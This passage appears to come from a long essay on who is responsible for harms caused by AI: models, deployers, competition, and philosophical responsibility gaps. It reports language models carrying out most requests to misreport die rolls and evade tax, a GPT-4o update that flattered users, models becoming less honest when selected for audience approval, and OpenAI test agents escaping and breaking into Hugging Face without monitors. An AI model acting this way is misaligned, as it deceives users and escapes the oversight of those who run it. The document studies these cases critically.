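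McDermid and colleagues still see value in testing models. A deployer has to know how a model tends to fail before it can work out what those failures would do in its own setting, and developers are well placed to find out. If a driving model performs badly in unfamiliar surroundings, someone taking it from France to Germany should check whether the road signs differ. They also warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so a deployer that uses one AI to check another may get less protection than it expects. In their version of the deployer view, the failure comes from the model, but the setting determines whether it hurts anyone. That position is more modest than Narayanan and Kapoor's title and easier to defend.

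### How the interface changes what people ask for

Deployers also decide how their staff and customers give instructions to an AI system, and this can affect which instructions they give. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this effect with die rolls. Participants observed ten rolls in private and earned one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six cents for a 6, so they could earn more by lying.

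The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine through one of three interfaces. The second study had 801 participants and let those with an interface choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever interface they had. Honesty rates were nearly the same in both studies.

| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
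|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each of the six outcomes | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of lying. Someone who writes a rule turning every 2 into a 6 has to face the fact that it is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Because the researchers assigned the interfaces at random, there is good evidence that the interface caused the large differences in the first study. The sums were tiny, though, and the lies cost no other participant anything, so the effect could be smaller in a bank, where a false report might ruin a customer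 or end a career.

A further study replaced the dials with ordinary written instructions and found that the model mattered as well. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and in the die task people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though they were paid to comply. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in a similar task about evading tax. Those models are now well out of date.

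Of the warnings the researchers then tried, an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most. A deployer could add such a ban without changing the model, but would have to foresee the particular kind of cheating. Köbis and colleagues consider this much harder to do at scale than giving every model one general warning. They would also avoid interfaces that let people claim not to know how the machine will interpret their instructions.

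### One model in two companies

A test of the deployer view keeps the model and changes the setting, which is the reverse of a test of the model view. For example, two building-supply firms might connect the same model to their accounts departments. At the first, the agent can read invoices and prepare payments, but only a clerk can edit a supplier's bank details, and the clerk must first phone the supplier on a number already on file. At the second, the agent can edit the details itself and pay any invoice under £50,000, and nobody checks the payments until the end of the month.

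A fraudster writes to both firms, posing as a timber merchant that has changed banks. Both agents take the email as genuine. The first passes the request to the clerk, who rings the merchant and discovers the fraud. The second updates the record and pays £38,000 that afternoon.

Since both agents made the same mistake, the model's error doesn't explain why only one firm lost money. The error still contributed to the loss, because the second firm would have lost nothing if the model had detected the fraud. A firm's expected number of losses is the number of fraudulent emails, multiplied by the chance that the model misses one, multiplied by the chance that nobody then stops the payment. If each firm receives 100 such emails a year and the model misses 2 per cent of them, the second firm, which has no checks, will lose money about twice a year. If the first firm's clerk catches nine in ten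 of the frauds that the model misses, that firm will lose money about once in five years. The second firm could match that without hiring anyone if the developer cut the model's error rate to 0.2 per cent. Either the developer or the second firm could have prevented most of the harm, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them should have.

Measurements suggest the deployer's share can be very large. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* describes tests of 11 models acting as email assistants under ten kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. One model let through between less than 1 per cent and 97 per cent of phishing messages, depending on its configuration. That range is wider than the gap Anthropic found between its own models in the sandbox escape tests. The model still mattered. The same prompt produced many more false alarms with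 some models than with others, so a firm that copies another's instructions but uses a different model may get different results.

There is less evidence about permissions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, unrestricted command-line access and orders to help any researcher who asked. Over two weeks, 20 colleagues made friendly and hostile requests, and the team recorded ten vulnerabilities and six instances of safe behaviour. The agents' setup resembles the second firm's more than the first's. But the study had no matching group of agents with tighter permissions, so nobody can tell how many of the ten vulnerabilities came from the access and how many from the models.

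Official advice favours the first firm's approach. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends least privilege in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It prefers limits built into the software to limits written in a prompt, because an agent might ignore an instruction not to make payments but can't make one without a payment tool. IMDA gives the example of Dayos, an automation company that sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, mostly simple ones such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

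### Buying what one cannot inspect

One objection is that it may seem unfair to blame deployers for an agent's mistakes when they don't understand what they are buying. The building-supply firms can't look inside the model, and a vendor may not even tell them what information an agent uses or where it stores their data.

Holders of the deployer view can reply that a deployer, unlike a passenger, chooses the task, the permissions and the supervision, and can do so without examining the model's internals. The first firm didn't need to know why the model treats fraudulent emails as genuine to block its access to the bank details. IMDA similarly advises companies to ask vendors for records of what their agents do and for ways to restrict each agent's access, and to use the agent for fewer tasks if the vendor can't provide them. Another of its examples, the drug company MSD, confines agents that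 come with a vendor's software to that software by default, because the vendor may not have tested them thoroughly elsewhere.

This is a good answer for permissions. It is less convincing for supervision, partly because the vendor often chooses the default. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In this mode an automatic classifier checks the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Customers can switch it off, and Anthropic temporarily left it off for large organisations so that their administrators could review the change. A small firm on one of the affected plans may never have decided how closely to supervise its agent.

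Supervision also tends to loosen with time. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic data showing that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without asking permission roughly 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Knowing how many harmful requests users approved would be more useful.

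The first firm's clerk could easily become less careful in the same way. After 200 calls to honest suppliers, the next one may seem unnecessary. If the clerk caught only half the frauds instead of nine in ten, the firm's expected losses would rise fivefold, with no change in the model or its permissions. The clerk might then take the blame for failing to supervise a system that worked too fast for anyone to follow. IMDA suggests that companies track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond, which would reveal some of this decline before it became expensive.

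Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on a person approving every action either. They expect the reviewer to start approving actions without checking them, or the arrangement to be "outcompeted by a less safe solution", and they prefer monitoring that calls on a person only when something looks wrong. Their worry about competition also applies to the building-supply firms. The first firm pays a clerk to make telephone calls and the second does not, so the second can charge less for timber until a fraudster writes to them.

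## The view that harm comes from competition and business incentives

The careless building-supply firm eventually bears the losses from its own carelessness. With about two frauds a year at £38,000 each, it loses about £76,000, while its careful rival loses about £7,600. If the clerk's calls cost £20,000 a year, they would save the careless firm more than they cost, and it will start making them once somebody does the sums. The market view concerns cases where nothing corrects a firm in this way. Its holders can accept that models have faults and that deployers make bad choices, but they claim that the same faults and choices will keep recurring, at one company or another, as long as they are profitable.

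### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose the fraudster asks the second firm's agent for the personal details of people who once applied for jobs there, and uses the details to empty their bank accounts. The applicants lose the same £76,000 a year and never find out where the leak was. A clerk who checked such requests would still prevent about £68,000 of losses for £20,000, but the firm now saves money by not employing one. Economists call a cost like this an externality, because it falls on people who have no part in the firm's sales. It doesn't depend on competition, since a firm with no rivals would save the same £20,000.

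*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) applies the argument to language models. Companies have clear incentives to make their models more persuasive, but the public suffers most of the harm from deceptive advertising and disinformation, and a company pays for that harm only if a court finds it liable. Economists would usually want to make the company pay, which is one purpose of liability law.

The Hugging Face incident was partly an externality. OpenAI ran the tests for its own purposes, and Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, contain it and report it to law enforcement, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But the incident also harmed OpenAI by delaying its research.

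### Races in which care costs the lead

A race can lead a firm to neglect even a harm that it would suffer itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives a simple model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

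Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. Against that, it has made a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

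*s* = µ / (*en*),

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. All of them would be better off with complete safety, since each would keep the same chance of winning. But from that position any team could gain by cutting a little, and so they all do.

The formulas for this case and two others give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1, the value at which skill and caution can make an equal difference to who wins.

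| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity and extra teams both increase the danger here. More surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't be very careful without risking its lead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1.

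Much of this follows from the assumption that caution always slows companies down and never helps them sell anything. Mowshowitz doubts that this is true of the AI industry. He argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the laboratories massively underinvest in alignment and that investing more would be "selfishly good" for them, partly because he expects sales to rise. If he is right, each laboratory is making a mistake it could correct alone, rather than being trapped in a dilemma. The philosopher Toby Ord objects on different grounds. He argues in *AI races*, an unpublished note, that companies are unlikely to settle at very low levels of safety because they all have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. Those options require some way of holding rivals to a bargain.

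### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the acceleration, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

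The GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the signature list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. He found SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, conspicuously missing.

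Some signatories added comments that go further than the letter. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seems to constrain all the laboratories to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he had seen the pace of AI pressure laboratories to cut corners on safety. Both men are well placed to know, and their statements are more direct than anything in the public record of the Hugging Face incident, but neither gave an example. A company also benefits from the claim, because it makes the company's own speed look involuntary and rules that bind its rivals look necessary. One signatory from OpenAI, Joseph Krisciunas, called his endorsement conflicted and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

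Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It also reports Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the break-in forced the company to pause its model training. So a laboratory can slow down alone, at least for some weeks and after a public embarrassment, though slowing down when nothing had gone wrong would be a harder test.

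Companies that want to slow down together may face problems under competition law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from testing jointly or sharing information, even when this would clearly help. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company that pauses on its own faces little antitrust risk, because the relevant kind of case requires an agreement. The risk from a joint pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. Pausing alone is therefore the safest option legally, but the company that does so loses its lead.

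### Selection for whatever sells

Externalities and races both involve a firm choosing to take less care, but selection can produce a harmful product without such a choice. A shop might try two AI-written descriptions of a lamp each week and keep whichever sells more. If exaggeration sells, the descriptions will be heavily exaggerated after a year, even though nobody asked for that. The same thing can happen between companies when customers leave a chatbot that corrects them for one that holds their attention.

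El and Zou tested whether selection of this kind makes language models less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two messages per item. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they compared each trained model with its original in head-to-head contests on items left out of training, and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material for false claims.

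The table gives the results for text feedback. An unchanged model would win 50 per cent of the time.

| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
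| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description did not mention. Another changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Despite instructions to stay truthful, the rate of misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In the exception, Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more accurate.

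The relative increases sound more dramatic than the rates. El and Zou's summary reports a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation, which the table shows as a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. For sales, the summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different training runs. The version of Llama that made the 6.3 per cent gain showed a rise of only 5.7 per cent in deceptive marketing.

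Simulated customers resembled real ones quite closely in one respect. When people compared Llama's product descriptions before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 56 per cent of cases (520 of 925), almost exactly the simulated figure. But the harms depended on who the simulated people were. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, the models won by at least as much on average. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18 and 19 per cent respectively, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

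No one in the experiment received the watch case, whereas a real buyer can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users may penalise invented claims. The experiment also compared the trained models with the original models, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so the extra training may account for some of the increase. The experiment shows that selection for approval can make a model less honest when the audience can't check what it reads. Many advertisements and most campaign messages are similarly hard for people to check.

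During the project, OpenAI's service rejected an attempt to train a model on the election material because the company blocks that use. El and Zou found no comparable block for sales or social media.

### How users' approval changed GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows a business incentive shaping a model's behaviour in the ordinary course of business. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the effect and began restoring the previous version the next day.

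During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, including whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70 per cent of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training will make flattery more common in every conversation where the model could give either answer.

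OpenAI then released the update based on the reactions of a small group of users who had tried it and seemed to like it, a decision the company now calls "the wrong call". Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and its other tests looked good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

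Holders of all three views can cite this episode as support. The fault was in the model, a change of instructions reduced it, and it got there because OpenAI had rewarded what pleased its customers. Only the market explanation gives a reason to expect the same fault wherever a company trains on approval. However, OpenAI didn't mention revenue or rivals in its account, and a charity that trained a chatbot on users' ratings might have made the same mistake. There is good evidence that the approval signal contributed to the flattery, but much weaker evidence that competition led OpenAI to use it.

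OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. This makes users' approval less likely to override a tester's doubts. The company still has to notice the problem, which was easy to do within days in this case because the flattery was so blatant.

### Which remedy a harmed person can get

The structure of a market also affects what happens after a harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that buys AI through a chain of suppliers. One model turns doctors' speech into notes, a records platform stores them, and another model reads the records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the speech model overall but makes it worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis model then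 misses high-risk patients, and its maker loses contracts and may never learn why.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four remedies and ask how easily the hospital and its patients could get each one under three market structures.

| Remedy | One company supplies the whole chain | One company supplies all the models, but the records platform is independent | Many independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
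| Stopping the harm | Hard, because the hospital can't reject one part and switching everything is expensive | The hospital may have to give up the whole bundle of models | The hospital can change its sepsis model, but the new one may read the same faulty notes |
| Correcting the fault | Technically easier, but the company sets the priorities | The platform may spot the change and negotiate a correction | Hard if suppliers don't know about one another |
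| Compensation | The company can blame the way the hospital set up the system | Weak competition gives the company little reason to offer it | Discounts and refunds are likely, and a lawsuit is fairly simple if someone can trace the fault |
| Preventing a repeat | The company can test and stage its updates alone, to suit its own aims | The platform can monitor updates if the others cooperate | Suppliers have reason to agree on shared standards |

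More competition helps the patient in only some rows of the table. It lets the hospital switch suppliers, but it also splits the supply chain among firms that can blame each other, which Hopkins and colleagues call a "nobody's fault" environment. A single supplier can find the fault more easily but has less reason to admit it. The case is hypothetical, so the table contains predictions rather than findings. These predictions suggest that breaking up a dominant AI company without requiring suppliers to keep records that others can follow could make it harder for a patient to learn what went wrong.

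### Whether the structure excuses everyone

If competition causes the harm, each company can say that its rivals would have done the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe come close to giving companies this defence when they assume, in their account of "structure", that changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the level of risk basically unchanged.

That assumption is about the total risk in an industry, but a victim suffers a particular harm. In their example, the Uber test car detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to have prevented the crash. If Uber's engineers had left emergency braking on, other companies might have gone on taking similar risks, but the woman would probably have lived. Explaining why the engineers felt pressure doesn't remove their part in her death, just as explaining why OpenAI valued users' approval doesn't remove its responsibility for the April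 update. OpenAI itself wrote that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly.

Competitive pressure may still excuse a company from slowing down alone while its rivals do not, but it doesn't excuse the company from trying to change the conditions that create it. Philosophers discuss this kind of shared duty in work on structural injustice. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws take roughly this position. They think coordination is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, and they call on the laboratories to immediately establish a joint framework for pacing. This is a fair demand of companies that can influence the rules. Altman says OpenAI helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", and a company with that much input into the rules can't treat them as outside its control, though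 a start-up with ten employees has a better excuse for doing so.

### Why firms under the same pressure differ

A second objection is that competition can't explain much if companies facing the same competition behave differently. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, but Anthropic froze its training environments in April 2026 to look for faults, while OpenAI ran its July hacking tests without the monitors it already used elsewhere. Someone who holds the deployer view will attribute the difference to the companies' decisions rather than to the market.

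Companies in the same race may behave differently because they are not under the same pressure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader's care depends on the size of its lead. Pressure also depends on conditions inside each company. Uber's engineers were trying to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit, and engineers at a rival with a secure budget would have had less reason to switch off emergency braking. Selection could also account for the differences, because under selection companies can differ for a time, and the only prediction is that the less careful ones will gain ground.

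These replies defend the view but make it less informative and harder to test. If pressure varies with each company's lead, budget and management, an investigator who knows that an industry is competitive still knows little about why one company switched off its monitors. And anyone who uses pressure to explain both careful and careless companies needs an independent measure of it, or no evidence could count against the explanation. The race model does make a testable prediction, that a company will take more care as its lead grows and less as a rival catches up. Testing it would require records of how long each developer spent checking each release and how far ahead it believed it was at the time.

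## Whether anyone is responsible for what a learning system does

Each of the three views can explain a harm without settling whether anyone deserves blame for it. Pressure from rivals doesn't excuse a company that chose to skip its checks, but some philosophers think ignorance might. They argue that if a machine learns its own behaviour and nobody could have predicted what it would do, it can cause serious harm for which no one is responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

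### The argument from control

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer tells buyers how its product behaves, and a buyer who uses it as described takes over both control and responsibility. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

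A learning machine has no fixed list of expected behaviours. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be close to the best possible, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a particular morning, because the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The lift also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

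The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines lack this knowledge and control for some of what the machines do.
3. Nobody else is responsible in their place, and neither is the machine.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do.
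5. Society must therefore give up these machines or accept the gap.

Matthias leaves the third step largely unstated. He thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic because simpler ones can't do the same work. He also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the argument, although a law can make a manufacturer pay for harm it could not have predicted.

The second step applies less well to today's language models than to the lift. A developer usually fixes a model's network before release, so it can test the network its customers will use. But a fixed network can still behave in ways its developer's tests did not reveal, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

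Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow considers three possible defendants. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and a weapon that learns will make choices they neither encouraged nor foresaw. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target. Sparrow rules out the aircraft itself because he thinks only something that can suffer can be punished.

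Sparrow then adds the premise that the respect soldiers owe their enemies requires, at a minimum, that somebody can answer for each death. If nobody can answer for the deaths that these weapons cause, using them is wrong. He therefore takes the option that Matthias dismissed, which is not to use such machines.

The weakest part of Sparrow's argument is his case against blaming the officer. He holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is doubtful even when the agent is a person, since someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder although the killer acted freely. Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. This comparison helps his critics, because most people would blame a commander who armed children, and his inability to control them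 would make him more blameworthy.

Others have tried to find someone to hold responsible where Sparrow finds no one. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility across the whole military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". That would answer part of Sparrow's worry about fairness, because a volunteer has less reason to complain about being blamed. But someone can agree to take the blame without deserving it. A general who accepted responsibility and then took every precaution would answer for the harm much as an insurer would, without being at fault.

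### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow write mostly about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility and argues that AI can open a gap in each.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | A partly automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
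| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis that she made with AI |
| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to the public | A contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | Seeing and fulfilling a duty to prevent harm | A technology manager sincerely believes that limiting her product's harm to users is not her job |

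Matthias's argument concerns only the first row. Gaps in accountability can exist even when everyone knows who is to blame, and they can be closed without predicting what the machine will do. For example, a welfare agency could refuse to buy software from a contractor that won't explain its mistakes. A company can also explain an incident fully without settling who is to blame. OpenAI's long account of the Hugging Face incident made the company more accountable but didn't establish whether any of its staff were culpable.

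The manager in the last row is a different case because she has a duty and doesn't see it, which makes her the fairly obvious person to criticise. If neither her training nor her employer ever raised the matter, that may excuse her, but one can then ask why her employer didn't. Calling this a responsibility gap is slightly misleading, because she has a responsibility and is neglecting it.

### Answering for the decision to deploy

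Many critics of Matthias reject the first step of his argument. They think it requires control over the particular outcome, when control over the risk is ordinarily enough for moral responsibility. A drunk driver can't predict which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, yet he is responsible if he does, because he knew he was endangering other people and could have chosen not to drive. Likewise, a company that knows its model is unpredictable can restrict the model's access, supervise it more closely or decide not to use it, and it has full control over that decision.

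Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote. He writes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls that "a different point", although for most victims it is the main one. The executive wants to know why the building had a lift that could strand people, and whether anyone had thought of limiting its waiting times. He has little interest in whether anyone could have predicted that morning's error.

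In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) takes the denial further by finding human decisions at every stage of a machine-learning system. Some people choose its objective and training data, and others decide where to deploy it, what to ask it and how to oversee it. Hilbert concludes that, at least with current systems, the chain of human intention never breaks. This is good evidence that there is always someone to question, but it doesn't show that any of these people did wrong, because a developer can carefully choose a sensible objective and still get a model that cheats. Hilbert allows for this by grading each party's responsibility according to how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

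The objection to Matthias succeeds wherever a deployer knew of the danger and accepted it too readily. In July 2026 OpenAI could not have predicted that its agents would choose Hugging Face. But when it restarted the tests after the alarm of 5 July, it could have imagined another escape.

A deployer that takes every reasonable precaution is harder to blame, particularly if nobody had considered that kind of harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who accept that nobody is culpable in such a case but deny that this is a new problem. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was at fault, and Simpson and Müller argue that society can tolerate this if engineers have made the risk as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute, because AI lacks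 the settled standard of reasonable care that engineers have for bridges.

They are right that standards are missing, but this makes the responsibility gap look temporary, because it should shrink as developers and deployers learn which precautions work. Meanwhile, a company that deploys a powerful system knows it is doing so before anyone has worked out what adequate care would be, and it can be held responsible for that choice.

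### Many hands and one company

A harm can also look like nobody's fault because so many people contributed to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied it to computing in the 1990s. She also warned then that people were coming to accept software faults as inevitable and to blame the computer for human mistakes.

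*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the problem with the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that would have warned the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to tell who was responsible for what, and how much. In a true responsibility gap, by contrast, an investigator who knew every fact would still find nobody to blame.

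AI makes the investigator's work harder. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds a problem of "many things". For example, a faulty sensor may cause a failure only when combined with particular software. The sensor and the software may both have passed through several companies over many years. He also points out that some of the people involved have an interest in misrepresenting what they did.

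The distinction between many hands and a true gap is useful but less clear than the ferry example suggests. Suppose 20 people each make a small decision that is reasonable given what they know, and the decisions are dangerous only in combination. No individual is guilty, so knowing all the facts would not reveal one. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations could produce gaps in culpability before anyone had built a learning machine.

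One answer is that a company can be responsible even when none of its employees is. This contradicts Matthias's third step, that nobody else is responsible in place of the individuals who lacked knowledge and control. A company can often gain both knowledge and control by combining what its departments know. The OpenAI team that found the agents' message board and the leaders who handled the July alarm might each plead ignorance of what the other knew, or of what it meant. The company has a weaker claim to ignorance, because it had both pieces of information and decided how its teams would share them.

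The ferry case shows what can happen without this idea. Prosecutors charged the ferry's operator with manslaughter, but the case failed in 1990 because they could not show that any one sufficiently senior person had been reckless. Under such a rule, a company whose knowledge is scattered widely enough would escape conviction, and the worst-organised companies would be the hardest to convict.

Critics reply that a company has no feelings and so can't suffer punishment, which was Sparrow's reason for not holding the aircraft responsible. Coeckelbergh also holds that an organisation's responsibility can still be traced to human beings. Still, a company can explain its actions, compensate people and change how it works, so it can give victims most of what they want from a responsible party. It is much less clear whether a company can deserve blame beyond what its members deserve.

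Anyone who accepts that companies can be responsible may have to consider whether machines can be too. The philosopher Christian List has argued that it may be plausible to treat some AI systems much like groups that act as agents, and *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the idea that a machine can deserve blame. For now, a company differs from a machine in practice because it has money and managers to whom a victim can complain.

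### Changing what blame is for

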